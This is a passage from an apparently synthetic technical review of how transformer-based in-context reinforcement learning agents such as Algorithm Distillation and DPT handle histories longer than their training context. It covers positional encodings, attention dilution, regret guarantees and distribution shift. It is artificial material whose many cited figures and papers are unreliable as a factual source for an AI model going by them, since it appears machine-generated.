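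None of these biases produces a random value at position $n+1$, but they can make an agent forget. A penalty of $r\,|i-j|$ in the score multiplies the attention weight by $e^{-r|i-j|}$, before the weights are scaled to sum to one. With $r=0.1$, ALiBi multiplies the weight of a reward ten transitions back, about 30 tokens away, by $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. For a reward 100 transitions back, the factor is $e^{-30}$, about one ten-trillionth. A head with this slope acts like a sliding window with soft edges, however long the input. That suits an agent that returns to the goal in every episode. In a bandit whose bad arms the agent tried long ago, it brings back the forgetting that the longer window was supposed to remove. Smaller slopes reach farther, and so does KerpleLog, whose factor at 300 tokens is 1/301 when $r_1=r_2=1$.

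A fixed penalty also limits which positions a head can pick out. In Singh and colleagues' copying task, ALiBi reached about 97% on long sequences when the target was one place back but only 11 to 13% when it was two places back, because the penalty always favours the nearest token.

### Rotary encodings

Most large language models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys. The rotation angle grows with position, at a different speed $\theta_i$ for each pair of coordinates. With $R_t$ for the rotation at position $t$, the score between a query at $m$ and a key at $t$ is

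$$(R_mW_Qx_m)^{\top}(R_tW_Kx_t)=x_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{t-m}W_Kx_t.$$

The absolute positions cancel, so the scores depend only on distance. At position $n+1$, every distance up to $n-1$ gives exactly the same scores as in training, and only the oldest token is at a new distance.

Unfamiliar distances can be harmful here because rotation can change the sign of a match's contribution to the attention score. In a head with 16 dimensions and the usual speeds, $\theta_i=10000^{-i/8}$ for $i=0,\dots,7$, the pair of dimensions with $i=5$ turns by 0.00316 radians per token. The ends of a training sequence are 449 tokens apart, so in training this pair turns by at most 1.42 radians, which has a cosine of 0.15. If its query and key parts point the same way before rotation, the pair therefore always adds to the score of a matching token in training. At a distance of 897 tokens, the angle is 2.84 radians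 and the cosine is −0.95, so the same match lowers the score.

The table again covers the model trained on 450 tokens and compares where the unfamiliar tokens are. The input at each step is all earlier transitions and the current observation.

| Choosing the action at step | Tokens in the input | On untrained entries of a learned table | At untrained distances from the current observation |
|---|---|---|---|
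| 150 | 448 | none | none |
| 151 | 451 | the current observation | first token of transition 1 |
| 200 | 598 | transitions 151–199 and the current observation | transitions 1–49 and one token of transition 50 |
| 300 | 898 | transitions 151–299 and the current observation | transitions 1–149 and one token of transition 150 |

Both columns have the same number of affected tokens. With a learned position table, the affected tokens are the newest, including the one from which the model chooses its action. With a rotary encoding or a relative bias, they are the oldest, so an agent may lose little if its recent transitions contain all the information it needs.

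This difference also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting sets of results on rotary encodings. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, with the target one place back, accuracy with rotary encodings fell only from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48, three times the longest training length. Attention still peaked at the right distance for every random seed and length, but the target received a smaller share because attention was spread over more tokens.

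Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay while keeping the context at 256 tokens. All the models did well at the trained delays. At other delays, the rotary model lost accuracy fastest, ALiBi did better, and a model with no positional encoding did best in most cases. Singh and colleagues had instead kept the distance familiar and lengthened the input. A rotary head can apply a learned distance in an input of any length, but training on delays of 15 to 25 does not prepare it for a delay of 40. An agent trained on 150 transitions that needs a reward from 200 transitions ago faces both a new distance and a new length.

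### Randomised positions

If the trouble is that large indices never occur in training, developers can make them occur without longer sequences. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, did this by drawing the indices at random:

1. Choose a maximum index $L$, larger than any length expected at test time.
2. For each training batch, draw a length $k$ of at most $N$, then draw $k$ different indices from 1 to $L$.
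3. Sort the indices and assign them to the tokens in order, so that a sequence of four tokens might get positions 31, 502, 977 and 1,840.
4. At test time, do the same with the longer sequence.

The model can then rely only on the order of the indices, since the gaps between them change from batch to batch. Ruoss and colleagues used $N=40$ and $L=2048$ and tested on lengths 41 to 500. They trained 6,000 models on 15 algorithmic tasks and compared standard encodings with randomised versions of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some tasks, with the standard version first. Chance is 50%, except for bucket sort, where it is 20%.

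| Task | Learned | Sinusoidal | Rotary | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket sort | 25.9 → 99.5 | 30.1 → 100.0 | 30.6 → 99.6 | 91.9 → 100.0 |
| Missing duplicate | 51.0 → 52.7 | 51.3 → 52.5 | 56.5 → 88.7 | 54.0 → 100.0 |
| Reverse string | 50.7 → 52.9 | 50.6 → 75.6 | 51.9 → 69.9 | 58.3 → 95.1 |
| Duplicate string | 50.8 → 53.0 | 50.7 → 72.4 | 50.9 → 68.9 | 51.7 → 75.1 |
| Binary addition | 49.8 → 61.7 | 49.8 → 64.4 | 50.4 → 60.2 | 54.3 → 64.5 |
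| Binary multiplication | 49.6 → 51.9 | 50.1 → 52.1 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 52.2 → 50.1 |

Across all 15 tasks, the best randomised encoding beat the best standard one by 12 percentage points on average and by 43.5 at most. On the missing-duplicate task, training on short sequences with random indices reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than training on sequences of up to 500. These scores overstate the typical performance of every method, since each is the best of 30 runs (ten random seeds at three learning rates).

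Randomisation gives every entry in the learned position table some training, which removes the failure that Singh and colleagues describe, yet accuracy on the string tasks barely changed. The reason is probably sparse coverage. With at most 40 tokens spread over 2,048 entries, a given entry occurs in about 1% of batches, and a given pair of entries occurs together in about one in 8,000. The model would have to learn the order of some two million pairs almost one by one. With sinusoidal and rotary encodings, a formula determines the order of neighbouring indices, so training on one pair carries over to others. The model solved bucket sort, where input order does not matter, even with a learned table.

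Training covers the table much better for the agent with 900 entries. Drawing 450 indices out of 900 trains each entry in half of the full-length batches and each pair in a quarter, so doubling the usable length looks feasible even with a learned table. However, Ruoss and colleagues note that the maximum test length has to be known in advance, and an agent that keeps acting has no natural maximum. Random gaps also make the spacing of the tokens irregular, so an index difference of three no longer corresponds to one transition, and the model has to tell observations, actions and rewards apart by their content.

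Shimizu and colleagues removed the fixed maximum. In training, they draw real numbers between 0 and 1 as positions and sort them. At test time, they space the tokens evenly over the same interval, so a longer input packs them more densely. On a copying task, the sinusoidal version kept roughly 80% accuracy at twice the training length, whereas a model without positional encoding fell to about 20% at one and a half times. Performance still deteriorates as inputs get longer. The scheme is also awkward for an agent with a growing history. Once the history exceeds the training length, each new token changes the positions of all earlier tokens, so the program must recompute the whole input at every step, as it does when a window with absolute encodings slides.

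### Length extrapolation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a best encoding, and recent evidence suggests there may not be one. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. For each task they tried nine encodings at three model sizes, with five random seeds for each combination. Sinusoidal encodings succeeded at looking up a token by its index, as long as the range of indices was bounded. Relative encodings succeeded at one-hop induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputting the token that followed it. Only one of the 27 combinations, a model without positional encoding, succeeded at checking whether brackets nested to any depth balance, and it did so with only one of its five seeds.

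Two of the tasks resemble what an in-context agent has to do. One-hop induction is close to recalling what happened the last time the agent was on its current square, and 5 of the 27 combinations extrapolated on it. Chains of two or three such lookups did not extrapolate. Deciding which of two symbols is more frequent, which resembles judging a bandit arm by its wins and losses, extrapolated to the longest inputs.

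Chance plays a large part in these successes. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues got a transformer trained on additions of up to 40 digits to add 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. They combined FIRE with randomised positions, wrote the digits in reverse order and labelled them so that the model could match them up. Randomised positions helped FIRE but harmed KerpleLog. The 98% result came from the best of ten runs, all of which had near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy at trained lengths but varied widely in accuracy on longer numbers. Changing only the order of the training data caused similar variation. A model's accuracy within its training length therefore gives little indication of its accuracy at longer lengths.

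Performance beyond the training length depends on the training procedure as well as the encoding. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tracked their performance on longer ones. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps, then declined as training continued. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a set of long-text tasks, but by the end of training it had fallen to almost half that peak. Dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the model's internal signals during training, largely prevented the decline. The encoding was the same throughout, so overfitting to the training length must be a separate cause.

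Vasylenko and colleagues got their most striking result with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After further training with dropout on texts of about 4,000 tokens, it retrieved a planted sentence perfectly from texts 64 times as long. This was partly due to the architecture. The layers with rotary encodings were restricted to a sliding window of 4,000 tokens, so they never had to handle distances longer than those in training. Only the layers without positional encodings could attend to the whole text.

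Developers of language models more often rescale the positions. Position interpolation multiplies each index by the ratio of the old length to the new, so if the length doubles to 900 tokens, the indices run from 0.5 to 450. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists this method and more elaborate ones such as YaRN, which adjusts the rotary speeds. These methods usually need extra training, and they do not remove the limit. In *Shuffle the Context* (2026), a Llama model extended with YaRN scored 42.0 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and 23.9 on inputs of 256,000, both beyond its training window. Training the model to give consistent answers when its rotary indices are perturbed improved these scores. In *Position as Probability*, Lee (2025) instead has the model learn its positions, maintaining a probability distribution over relative positions, and reports accurate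 results on arithmetic and string tasks at up to ten times the training length.

### What this means for in-context agents

The main in-context agents mostly avoid untrained positions. AD uses a sliding window, so it never reaches one. Laskin and colleagues list its encoding only as "absolute", which could mean a learned table or sinusoidal vectors. If someone doubled the window, a learned table should cause trouble as soon as the history outgrew the training length, while sinusoidal vectors should do so only some way later. The original DPT has no positional encoding, so it has no untrained position vectors.

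AMAGO, an agent that learns by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, avoids the problem but needs more computing resources. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) warn in *AMAGO* that training on sequences shorter than those at test time leads to out-of-distribution behaviour, so by default they train on contexts as long as the entire test run. For a memory test that requires information from the first step at the end, they used contexts of 10,000 steps, the most that fitted in their GPU's memory.

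No known experiment trains the same in-context agent with several positional encodings and then runs it past its training context length. The SafeDarkRoom comparison of short and long training sequences shows that longer inputs can do harm, but it does not separate the effects of untrained positions, attention spread over more tokens, and histories unlike the training data.

Results from language and algorithmic tasks only partly fill this gap. They establish how each encoding behaves at untrained positions, since the formulas are the same whatever the tokens represent, but they are a poor guide to how much return an agent would lose. String tasks probably exaggerate the harm, because reversing a string requires the exact position of every symbol and one misplaced symbol counts as an error. In Dark Room, the coordinates and the reward identify the goal wherever they appear in the input. String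 tasks also understate the harm in one respect, because an agent's bad action enters its own history and affects later actions. Nevermann and Gros, for instance, scored each prediction with the correct earlier tokens in the input, so a wrong prediction could not affect later ones.

Researchers also report these results in ways that make them look better than a developer should expect. Ruoss and colleagues picked the best of 30 runs, and Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if any seed succeeded, but a developer who trains one agent gets only one run. Laskin and colleagues averaged over five trained models, which is enough for a method that works reliably but could easily miss a failure or success that occurs in one run out of ten.

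The missing experiment would take little compute, because AD in the small Dark Room has a context of only 80 transitions. One could train AD with each of the four kinds of encoding, in standard and randomised versions, and double the window at test time. Both versions of an encoding would receive the same number of tokens, so a consistent advantage for the randomised version would suggest that untrained positions cause the decline in performance. If performance declined equally with both versions, the length of the input or its contents would be the more likely cause.

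## Attention over longer histories without positional encoding

The original DPT has no positional encoding, so untrained positions cannot explain any failure on long histories. Lee and colleagues left it out because the order of the transitions seldom matters. A visit to the goal, for example, is equally informative whether it comes third or ninetieth in the set. The input is a token for the query state, with zeros in place of the action, next state and reward, followed by one token per transition. In their bandit experiments, Lee and colleagues also shuffled the transitions, except in a version with linear rewards. They acknowledge that order can matter when the data come from a learning algorithm such as PPO or Thompson sampling.

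If a model trained on 500 transitions receives 2,000, attention must divide a total weight of one among four times as many tokens, even if every token is of a kind that appeared in training.

### How the weight on one transition shrinks

Take a history of $n$ transitions in which only one matters for the current decision, and let its attention score exceed all the others by $d$. Its weight is then

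$$w=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}.$$

| Transitions | Weight at $d=5$ | $d$ needed for a weight of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 7.1 |

To keep the weight constant between 500 and 2,000 transitions, $d$ has to grow by $\ln(1999/499)$, or about 1.4. The first layer cannot increase $d$ as the history grows, because its scores depend only on the contents of the two tokens. Later layers could sharpen their attention over longer histories, but they are not trained to do so correctly beyond the training context length. These layers receive the important transition at less than a third of its former strength, mixed with an average of everything else. That may still be enough to select the right action, so dilution should cause performance to decline gradually rather than fail suddenly at a particular length.

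The effect also occurs when the other scores are unequal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats them as random, which replaces $n-1$ with roughly $(n-1)M$, where $M$ is the average of the irrelevant scores after subtracting their mean and exponentiating. If those scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weight at 500 transitions is 0.15 instead of 0.23. The extra score needed to keep the same weight at 2,000 transitions is still about 1.4.

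### When dilution is harmless

With $k$ relevant transitions instead of one, their combined weight is

$$w_k=\frac{k\,e^{d}}{k\,e^{d}+n-k}.$$

If $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, the total weight on the relevant transitions does not depend on the history's length. At $d=5$, one relevant transition in 100 gets a weight of 0.60, and 20 in 2,000 get a combined 0.60. Dilution is therefore a problem for information that stays the same size while the history grows. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of text generation, defines dilution as the falling total weight on a prefix of fixed length.

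A Dark Room agent that has found the goal is mostly safe. In the 10-by-10 room, even a goal in the opposite corner is 18 moves away, so a good episode adds 83 rewarded transitions out of 100. The risk is greatest for an agent that reached the goal once and then spent several episodes away from it.

Bandits are a mixed case because a good learner pulls the best arm more and more often. The evidence for that arm keeps its share of the history, but the evidence against the other arms becomes a smaller share. For a head that attends to pulls of one bad arm with $d=5$, 20 pulls in a history of 500 get a combined weight of 0.86, and the same 20 in a history of 2,000 get 0.60. This is milder than the forgetting caused by a sliding window, which removes the pulls altogether. It also partly corrects itself, since a learner whose estimate of the arm becomes less certain will pull it again and gain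 new evidence.

The query state, however, appears in only one token, at the front of the sequence, no matter how many transitions follow. DPT makes its prediction at the last transition's token, which has to get the query state from that one token. The query state is constant in a bandit, but in Dark Room it is the agent's current square. If the query token's attention score exceeded each transition token's by $d=5$, the last token's direct weight on it would fall from 0.60 with 100 transitions to 0.04 with 4,000. Tokens early in the sequence have few other tokens to attend to, so they pick up the query state, and later layers can read it from them. Averaged over all transition tokens, the first-layer weight on the query state falls proportionally less, from 0.76 to 0.12. The zero padding also makes the query token easy to recognise, so its score advantage may be much larger than 5. At $d=10$,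 its direct weight would still be 0.85 with 4,000 transitions. Lee and colleagues' experiments do not report these scores for DPT, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Order and count still leak in

A causal transformer can still detect order without positional encoding. The first transition's token can attend only to the query state and itself, while the 500th can attend to everything before it, so the same transition gets a different internal representation depending on its place. The last transition also differs from the others because the model predicts from its token. Shuffling during training teaches the model to ignore these differences at trained lengths, but the architecture still produces them.

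Chen and colleagues' test of an order-blind version of DPT does not isolate this leak, because they made four changes at once. They removed the learned positions, let tokens attend in both directions, averaged the outputs and put the transitions in a fixed order.

Causal attention can also provide a count of the transitions in the context. The model needs this count because attention computes averages, and the average reward can be the same after ten pulls as after a thousand, though a posterior sampler should be far more certain after a thousand. A head that attends equally to $n$ transitions and the query token gives the query token a weight of $1/(n+1)$, which later layers can use to measure length.

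This signal extrapolates badly. It falls from 0.5 with one transition to 0.002 with 500, then by only another 0.0015 up to 2,000, so a model that relies on it would treat 2,000 transitions much like 500. If a head favours the query token by $d=5$, its signal changes clearly between 500 and 2,000 transitions, from 0.23 to 0.07, but later layers received no values that low in training.

A count that stops rising would reduce total reward substantially only in the long run. For example, suppose two arms' average payouts differ by 0.05, the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in Lee and colleagues' work, and each arm is pulled equally often. If the observed averages are exactly right, a posterior sampler with a flat prior picks the worse arm about 3% of the time after 500 pulls and about once in 10,000 after 2,000. A model whose confidence stays at the 500-pull level would keep picking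 the worse arm about 3% of the time, losing an average of only 0.0016 per pull for as long as it runs.

### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to multiply all attention scores by a factor that grows with that logarithm too. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes this for language models and reports better retrieval of key information from long texts. Length generalisation was best when models used this scaling from the start of pretraining, but it also improved somewhat in models that switched during or after pretraining.

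Applied to the example above, with a factor of 1 at 500 transitions, the scaling raises an advantage of 5 to 6.1 at 2,000. The weight is then 0.18, compared with 0.07 without scaling and 0.23 at the original length. More generally, the scaled advantage is $c\ln n$, where $c=d/\ln 500$, and the weight becomes

$$w=\frac{n^{c}}{n^{c}+n-1}.$$

The weight still tends to zero if $c$ is below 1, though more slowly, and tends to one if $c$ is above 1. The threshold corresponds to an advantage of $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, at the training length, so the same factor can leave one head's attention too diffuse and make another's too sharp.

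Theorists disagree about how fast the factor should grow, with answers ranging from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile these results by proving that the right rate depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. If the factor grows more slowly than this rate, attention cannot separate the leading competitors, and if it grows faster, the spread of attention collapses. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes the same two failures for randomly placed tokens, where attention either averages over a growing number of them or selects only the nearest.

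An in-context agent needs sharp attention to find the one transition that contains the goal, and broad attention to estimate a bandit arm's payout by averaging over many pulls. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a head that averages over 100 pulls has a standard error of 0.03, while a head that collapses onto a single pull has an error of 0.3. This fits the argument of *AdaRoPE* (2026) that a uniform factor cannot suit every head, and that each head should have its own.

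*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers another modification, a learned constant in the softmax denominator. The token weights then need not sum to one, so when no token is relevant, a head can output a value near zero instead of an average of irrelevant tokens. That would suit an agent that has not found the goal yet.

Even a well-chosen factor corrects only for the number of tokens. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, separates the effect of token count from changes in the contrast between the highest scores and the rest. This contrast can fall as an agent's history grows, for instance if the agent keeps circling near the goal and adds many transitions that resemble the useful one. The advantage $d$ then shrinks, and the agent needs a larger factor than the 1.4 calculated above.

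### The lengths DPT's experiments cover

Lee and colleagues trained their main DPT bandit model on sets of up to 500 pulls from five-armed bandits and tested it online for 500 steps. Averaged over 200 test tasks, its cumulative regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. DPT also performed well when they changed the noise level and the type of reward at test time. These results are evidence that DPT is robust to new tasks, but the runs stop at 500 steps, the maximum length used in training.

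The navigation tests run for much longer. In Dark Room, the model trained on sets of 100 steps and acted for 4,000. In Miniworld, a 3D room where the agent uses camera images to find the box of the right colour, the training sets had 50 steps and the test lasted 40 episodes of 50 steps, or 2,000 in total. DPT learned faster than AD in both. If DPT's input included the whole history, it handled histories 40 times as long as those in training, which would be strong evidence that dilution does little harm in these tasks.

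The appendix gives no rule for what happens after the first 100 transitions. The program may have kept only the latest episode, kept everything, or selected transitions in some other way. The return could be stable in any of these cases, since a single successful episode contains the goal's location dozens of times. The 40-episode curves are therefore not evidence for or against length extrapolation.

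An ablation of context size could have shown how DPT's return depends on the length of the history. In the main text of their preprint, Lee and colleagues announce an analysis of DPT's sensitivity to "the context size and amount of pretraining data", but the appendices of the preprint and the published version vary the number of layers, attention heads, embedding dimensions and training samples, not the context size. In offline Dark Room, the return barely depended on model size and fell when they cut the training data to a tenth.

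*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extended DPT to hundreds of tasks from many domains. Its main gain is in generalisation to held-out tasks, which does not establish how an agent behaves once its history is longer than the sets it was trained on.

### What the posterior-sampling guarantee covers

DPT's theoretical guarantee might seem to fill this gap, because its regret bound applies to any number of episodes $K$. The bound rests on a simple observation about the training labels. Each label is an optimal action in the task $\tau$ that produced the dataset $D$, so the best possible prediction weights the tasks by how plausible $D$ makes them:

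$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s).$$

Sampling an action from this distribution is posterior sampling, which essentially completes the argument for bandits. In tasks with longer episodes, a posterior sampler draws one task and keeps it for the whole episode, while plain DPT in effect draws a new one at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore analyse a modified model that also receives the states and actions so far in the current episode. They prove that it produces every possible episode with the same probability as posterior sampling if the data are compliant and the model matches the training distribution exactly for every query state, dataset and partial episode.

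"Every dataset" can only mean every dataset that could occur in training. If the training datasets have at most $n$ transitions, a dataset of $n+1$ transitions has probability zero, and the conditional probability the model should match is undefined. Two models can then agree up to $n$ transitions and differ in every prediction after that. One might continue as a posterior sampler while the other always pulls the first arm. Both have the same training loss and satisfy the assumption. If the first arm is worse than the best by $\Delta$, the second model loses $\Delta$ on every pull from then on.

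This is why the regret bound requires training sets as long as the whole test run. The bandit experiment meets this condition, with 500 pulls in training and 500 at test time, but the Dark Room test does not. Since decisions in each episode use only data from earlier episodes, 100 transitions are enough for the first two episodes but not for the third.

Longer training sets alone would not bring the Dark Room test under the guarantee. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

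$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

where $C$ limits how much more likely any task may be at test time than in training. The 20 test goals never occurred in training, so no finite $C$ exists. Even for familiar goals, the bound would be uninformative at this scale. With $H=100$, $S=100$, $A=5$ and $K=40$, it comes to about 1.4 million, although the agent cannot lose more than 4,000 in total. It drops below the largest possible regret only after about five million episodes.

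Later theory replaces the perfect match with a more realistic assumption but keeps the fixed length. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse AD and DPT together and bound the error of models trained on finite data. All environments in their framework have the same number of rounds $T$, and the tokens encode the time step. Instead of using softmax, their attention layers average their outputs over the $i$ tokens so far. With fixed scores, a single relevant transition's contribution therefore shrinks as $1/i$, by a factor of four between 500 and 2,000 tokens. A model could use the encoded time step to undo this by multiplying by $i$, but it would have to learn to do so for values of $i$ above those in training.

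Real models also drift from posterior sampling as histories grow within the trained range. A posterior sampler's current probability of choosing an arm must equal its expected probability after another 100 pulls, averaged over the continuations it predicts. Chen and colleagues tested this on two variants of DPT that also predict rewards, so they can generate their own continuations. Each model generated 5,000 continuations from one fixed starting history per setting, and no history exceeded the training length of 500 pulls (200 for linear bandits). The first variant's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test. The second variant, which learned to continue the histories of Thompson sampling, passed only two of its tests.

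With 5,000 continuations, such a test can detect drifts too small to matter. In Gaussian bandits, the second variant's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, so the drift is compatible with good performance up to 500 pulls. However, the drift does mean that low regret at the training length is no evidence that the model has learned the posterior updates that would keep its regret low at longer lengths.

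## Histories that stop resembling the training data

A sliding window keeps an agent's input at a trained length and its tokens in trained positions, but it does not control what the input contains. The actions in the training contexts were chosen by a source algorithm or a data-collection policy, whereas at test time the model chooses them. A context of 80 transitions can therefore be unlike any in the training data, even if every training context had that length.

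### Two sources of histories

Let $f$ be the policy or algorithm that produced the training contexts and $\pi_\theta$ the trained model. In a task $M$, leaving out the first observation, a history $h$ of $t$ steps has probability

$$p_{\text{train}}(h\mid M)=\prod_{s\le t} f(a_s\mid h_{<s},o_s)\,P_M(r_s,o_{s+1}\mid o_s,a_s)$$

in training and

$$p_{\text{test}}(h\mid M)=\prod_{s\le t} \pi_\theta(a_s\mid h_{<s},o_s)\,P_M(r_s,o_{s+1}\mid o_s,a_s)$$

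at test time. The task responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the task's factors cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(h\mid M)}{p_{\text{train}}(h\mid M)}=\prod_{s\le t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_s\mid h_{<s},o_s)}{f(a_s\mid h_{<s},o_s)}.$$

Wang and colleagues describe the same mismatch and point out that a low training loss therefore does not directly guarantee a low test loss.

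In AD, $f$ is the source algorithm, which the model learns to imitate. If it imitates $f$ perfectly, every factor is 1 and there is no mismatch. In DPT, $f$ only collects the data while the model learns the optimal action, so training moves the model's action probabilities away from those of $f$. In Dark Room, a random policy chooses each of the five actions with probability 1/5, while a model that is certain of its action chooses it with probability 1. The ratio therefore grows fivefold with every step and reaches about $10^{14}$ after 20 steps. The error bound of Lin and colleagues contains a similar ratio, between the algorithm that collected the data and the one the model should imitate. Wang and colleagues note that this ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which makes the bound vacuous.

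Wang and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal decision function, which makes the best possible prediction from each history, minimises the training loss whatever policy $f$ collected the data. A model that matched this function on every history would act equally well on the histories its own actions produce, despite their mismatch with the training data. But the loss does not constrain the model on histories that $f$ never produces, and with finite data it constrains the model only weakly on histories that $f$ rarely produces.

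Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed DPT visits different states from those in its training queries, and they expect diverse pretraining data to give some robustness. Their Dark Room result supports this. In a good 100-step episode, the agent spends most of its steps on the goal collecting rewards, which a random policy would almost never do. DPT still learned faster than AD there. An unfamiliar mix of transitions evidently does little harm when a single rewarded transition is enough to choose the right action.

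### How an error enters the history

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on dialogue agents trained on recorded conversations, gives a simple inequality for the growth of the mismatch. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two distributions over histories at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Then

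$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t.$$

If $\varepsilon_t$ equals $\varepsilon$ at every step, the distance at step $t$ is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. The sum of these distances over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, which grows with the square of $H$.

Suppose that on 1% of steps an AD agent takes a stray action, meaning one that the source algorithm would not have taken. About 45% of 80-transition windows then contain no stray actions, while a full history of 1,000 transitions almost always contains several. If the error rate stays at 1%, a sliding window of 80 transitions seems to limit the damage, since it holds an average of 0.8 stray actions however long the run lasts. But the rate will rise if a stray action in the context makes the next one more likely.

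The dialogue paper illustrates such a rise with a maths tutor. The agent gives a wrong explanation and the student replies in confusion, but the agent has never trained on conversations in which it had to correct itself. Mistakes in Dark Room are easier to recover from. An agent that steps off the goal loses one reward if it steps straight back. Its training data contain many examples of stepping back if the source algorithm was still exploring, but none if the source was an expert that never leaves the goal.

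Action probabilities can also drift with little effect on regret, as they did for the DPT variant whose regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues tested whether DPT ignores the order of past pulls, using contexts it had collected itself and contexts from another policy. DPT failed the test on both. The evidence of a shift was stronger for self-collected contexts in Gaussian bandits and for supplied contexts in Bernoulli bandits, where rewards are 0 or 1. Self-generated histories are therefore unlikely to be the main reason their DPT departs from posterior sampling within its trained length.

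### Success and failure loops in Dark Room

An agent that learns by small weight updates changes its policy slowly. Laskin and colleagues trained a source algorithm with a single actor on Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent must find a key before a door, and each history ran for 2,000 episodes. Four consecutive episodes look much alike, so a good prediction of the next episode is roughly a repeat of the last, with a slight improvement. A model that learns to repeat in this way can continue a run of successes or failures.

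In the 9 by 9 room with the goal three moves from the centre and a window of 80 transitions, 72 transitions carry a reward after four good episodes. In the training data, windows like this come from late in learning, when the source algorithm went straight to the goal. The model does the same, and 18 new rewarded transitions replace 18 old ones. If it then earns no reward for a whole episode, the window still holds 54 rewarded transitions and the goal's location, so the model will normally reach the goal again in the next episode.

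After four episodes without any reward, the window holds 80 transitions, none of which shows where the goal is. In the training data, windows like this come from early in learning, when the source algorithm wandered, so the model wanders too. If it misses the goal again, its next window looks the same, but it can still find the goal quickly by covering enough of the room. The agent is more likely to get stuck when its failures share a pattern, for example when it has walked to the same empty corner four times. The missing rewards favour renewed exploration, while the repeated actions favour a fifth visit. A source algorithm that learns from its rewards rarely produces such windows, so training does little to determine which influence is stronger.

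The period after the agent first reaches the goal falls between the two loops. That transition stays in the context window for 80 steps, or about four episodes. If the agent has an independent probability $s$ of returning to the goal in each episode, the goal's location leaves the window with probability $(1-s)^4$.

| Chance of returning in each episode | Chance of losing the goal's location |
|---|---|
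| 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 41% |

In a real agent, $s$ depends on the window, because more successes in the context make another success more likely. Luck in the first few episodes can therefore lead two runs of the same model on the same task into different loops.

The best evidence for such loops comes from a test in which Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance. AD improved on every starting policy, but the expert distillation control improved only slightly at first and then stayed near the level of the policy in its context. AD avoided the loop because its training data include the step from a poor policy to a better one. However, the poor contexts in this test came from the source algorithm and so resembled AD's training data. The test therefore does not show that AD can recover from a context full of its own mistakes.

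An agent with no successes in its context can also get one by chance. Starting from an empty context, expert distillation improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where episodes start at random positions, but not in the navigation tasks with a fixed start. Laskin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent sometimes starting next to the key.

Wang and colleagues prove that in some linear bandit and pricing problems, even the Bayes-optimal predictor for squared error has regret that keeps growing linearly. Suppose, for example, that a seller faces one of two equally plausible markets, with best prices of 4 and 6. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. If both markets have the same expected sales at that price, the seller cannot learn from sales which market it is in, and keeps charging 5. Models that sample from a set of discrete actions, as DPT does, avoid this because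 sampling produces some exploration.

Random errors can have the same benefit. For a finite number $k$ of possible tasks, Wang and colleagues bound the regret over $T$ steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T+\frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ limits the expected reward lost per step by deviating from the Bayes-optimal function, and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least information a step yields about the true task. Errors that reveal something about the task shrink the second term, but the first keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. The bound also assumes that both quantities hold for every possible history, and training gives no assurance of that for histories unlike the training data.

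### Beyond the training-history horizon

In the setup of Ma and colleagues, AD's training histories end after 50 episodes, but the contents of a sliding window may not show that the model has passed that point. When the window contains good episodes, the matching training data comes from near the end of the source algorithm's training, so a model that imitates it accurately levels off at the source's final policy. If that policy is poor, AD's return will plateau below the optimum even though the model handles long histories correctly.

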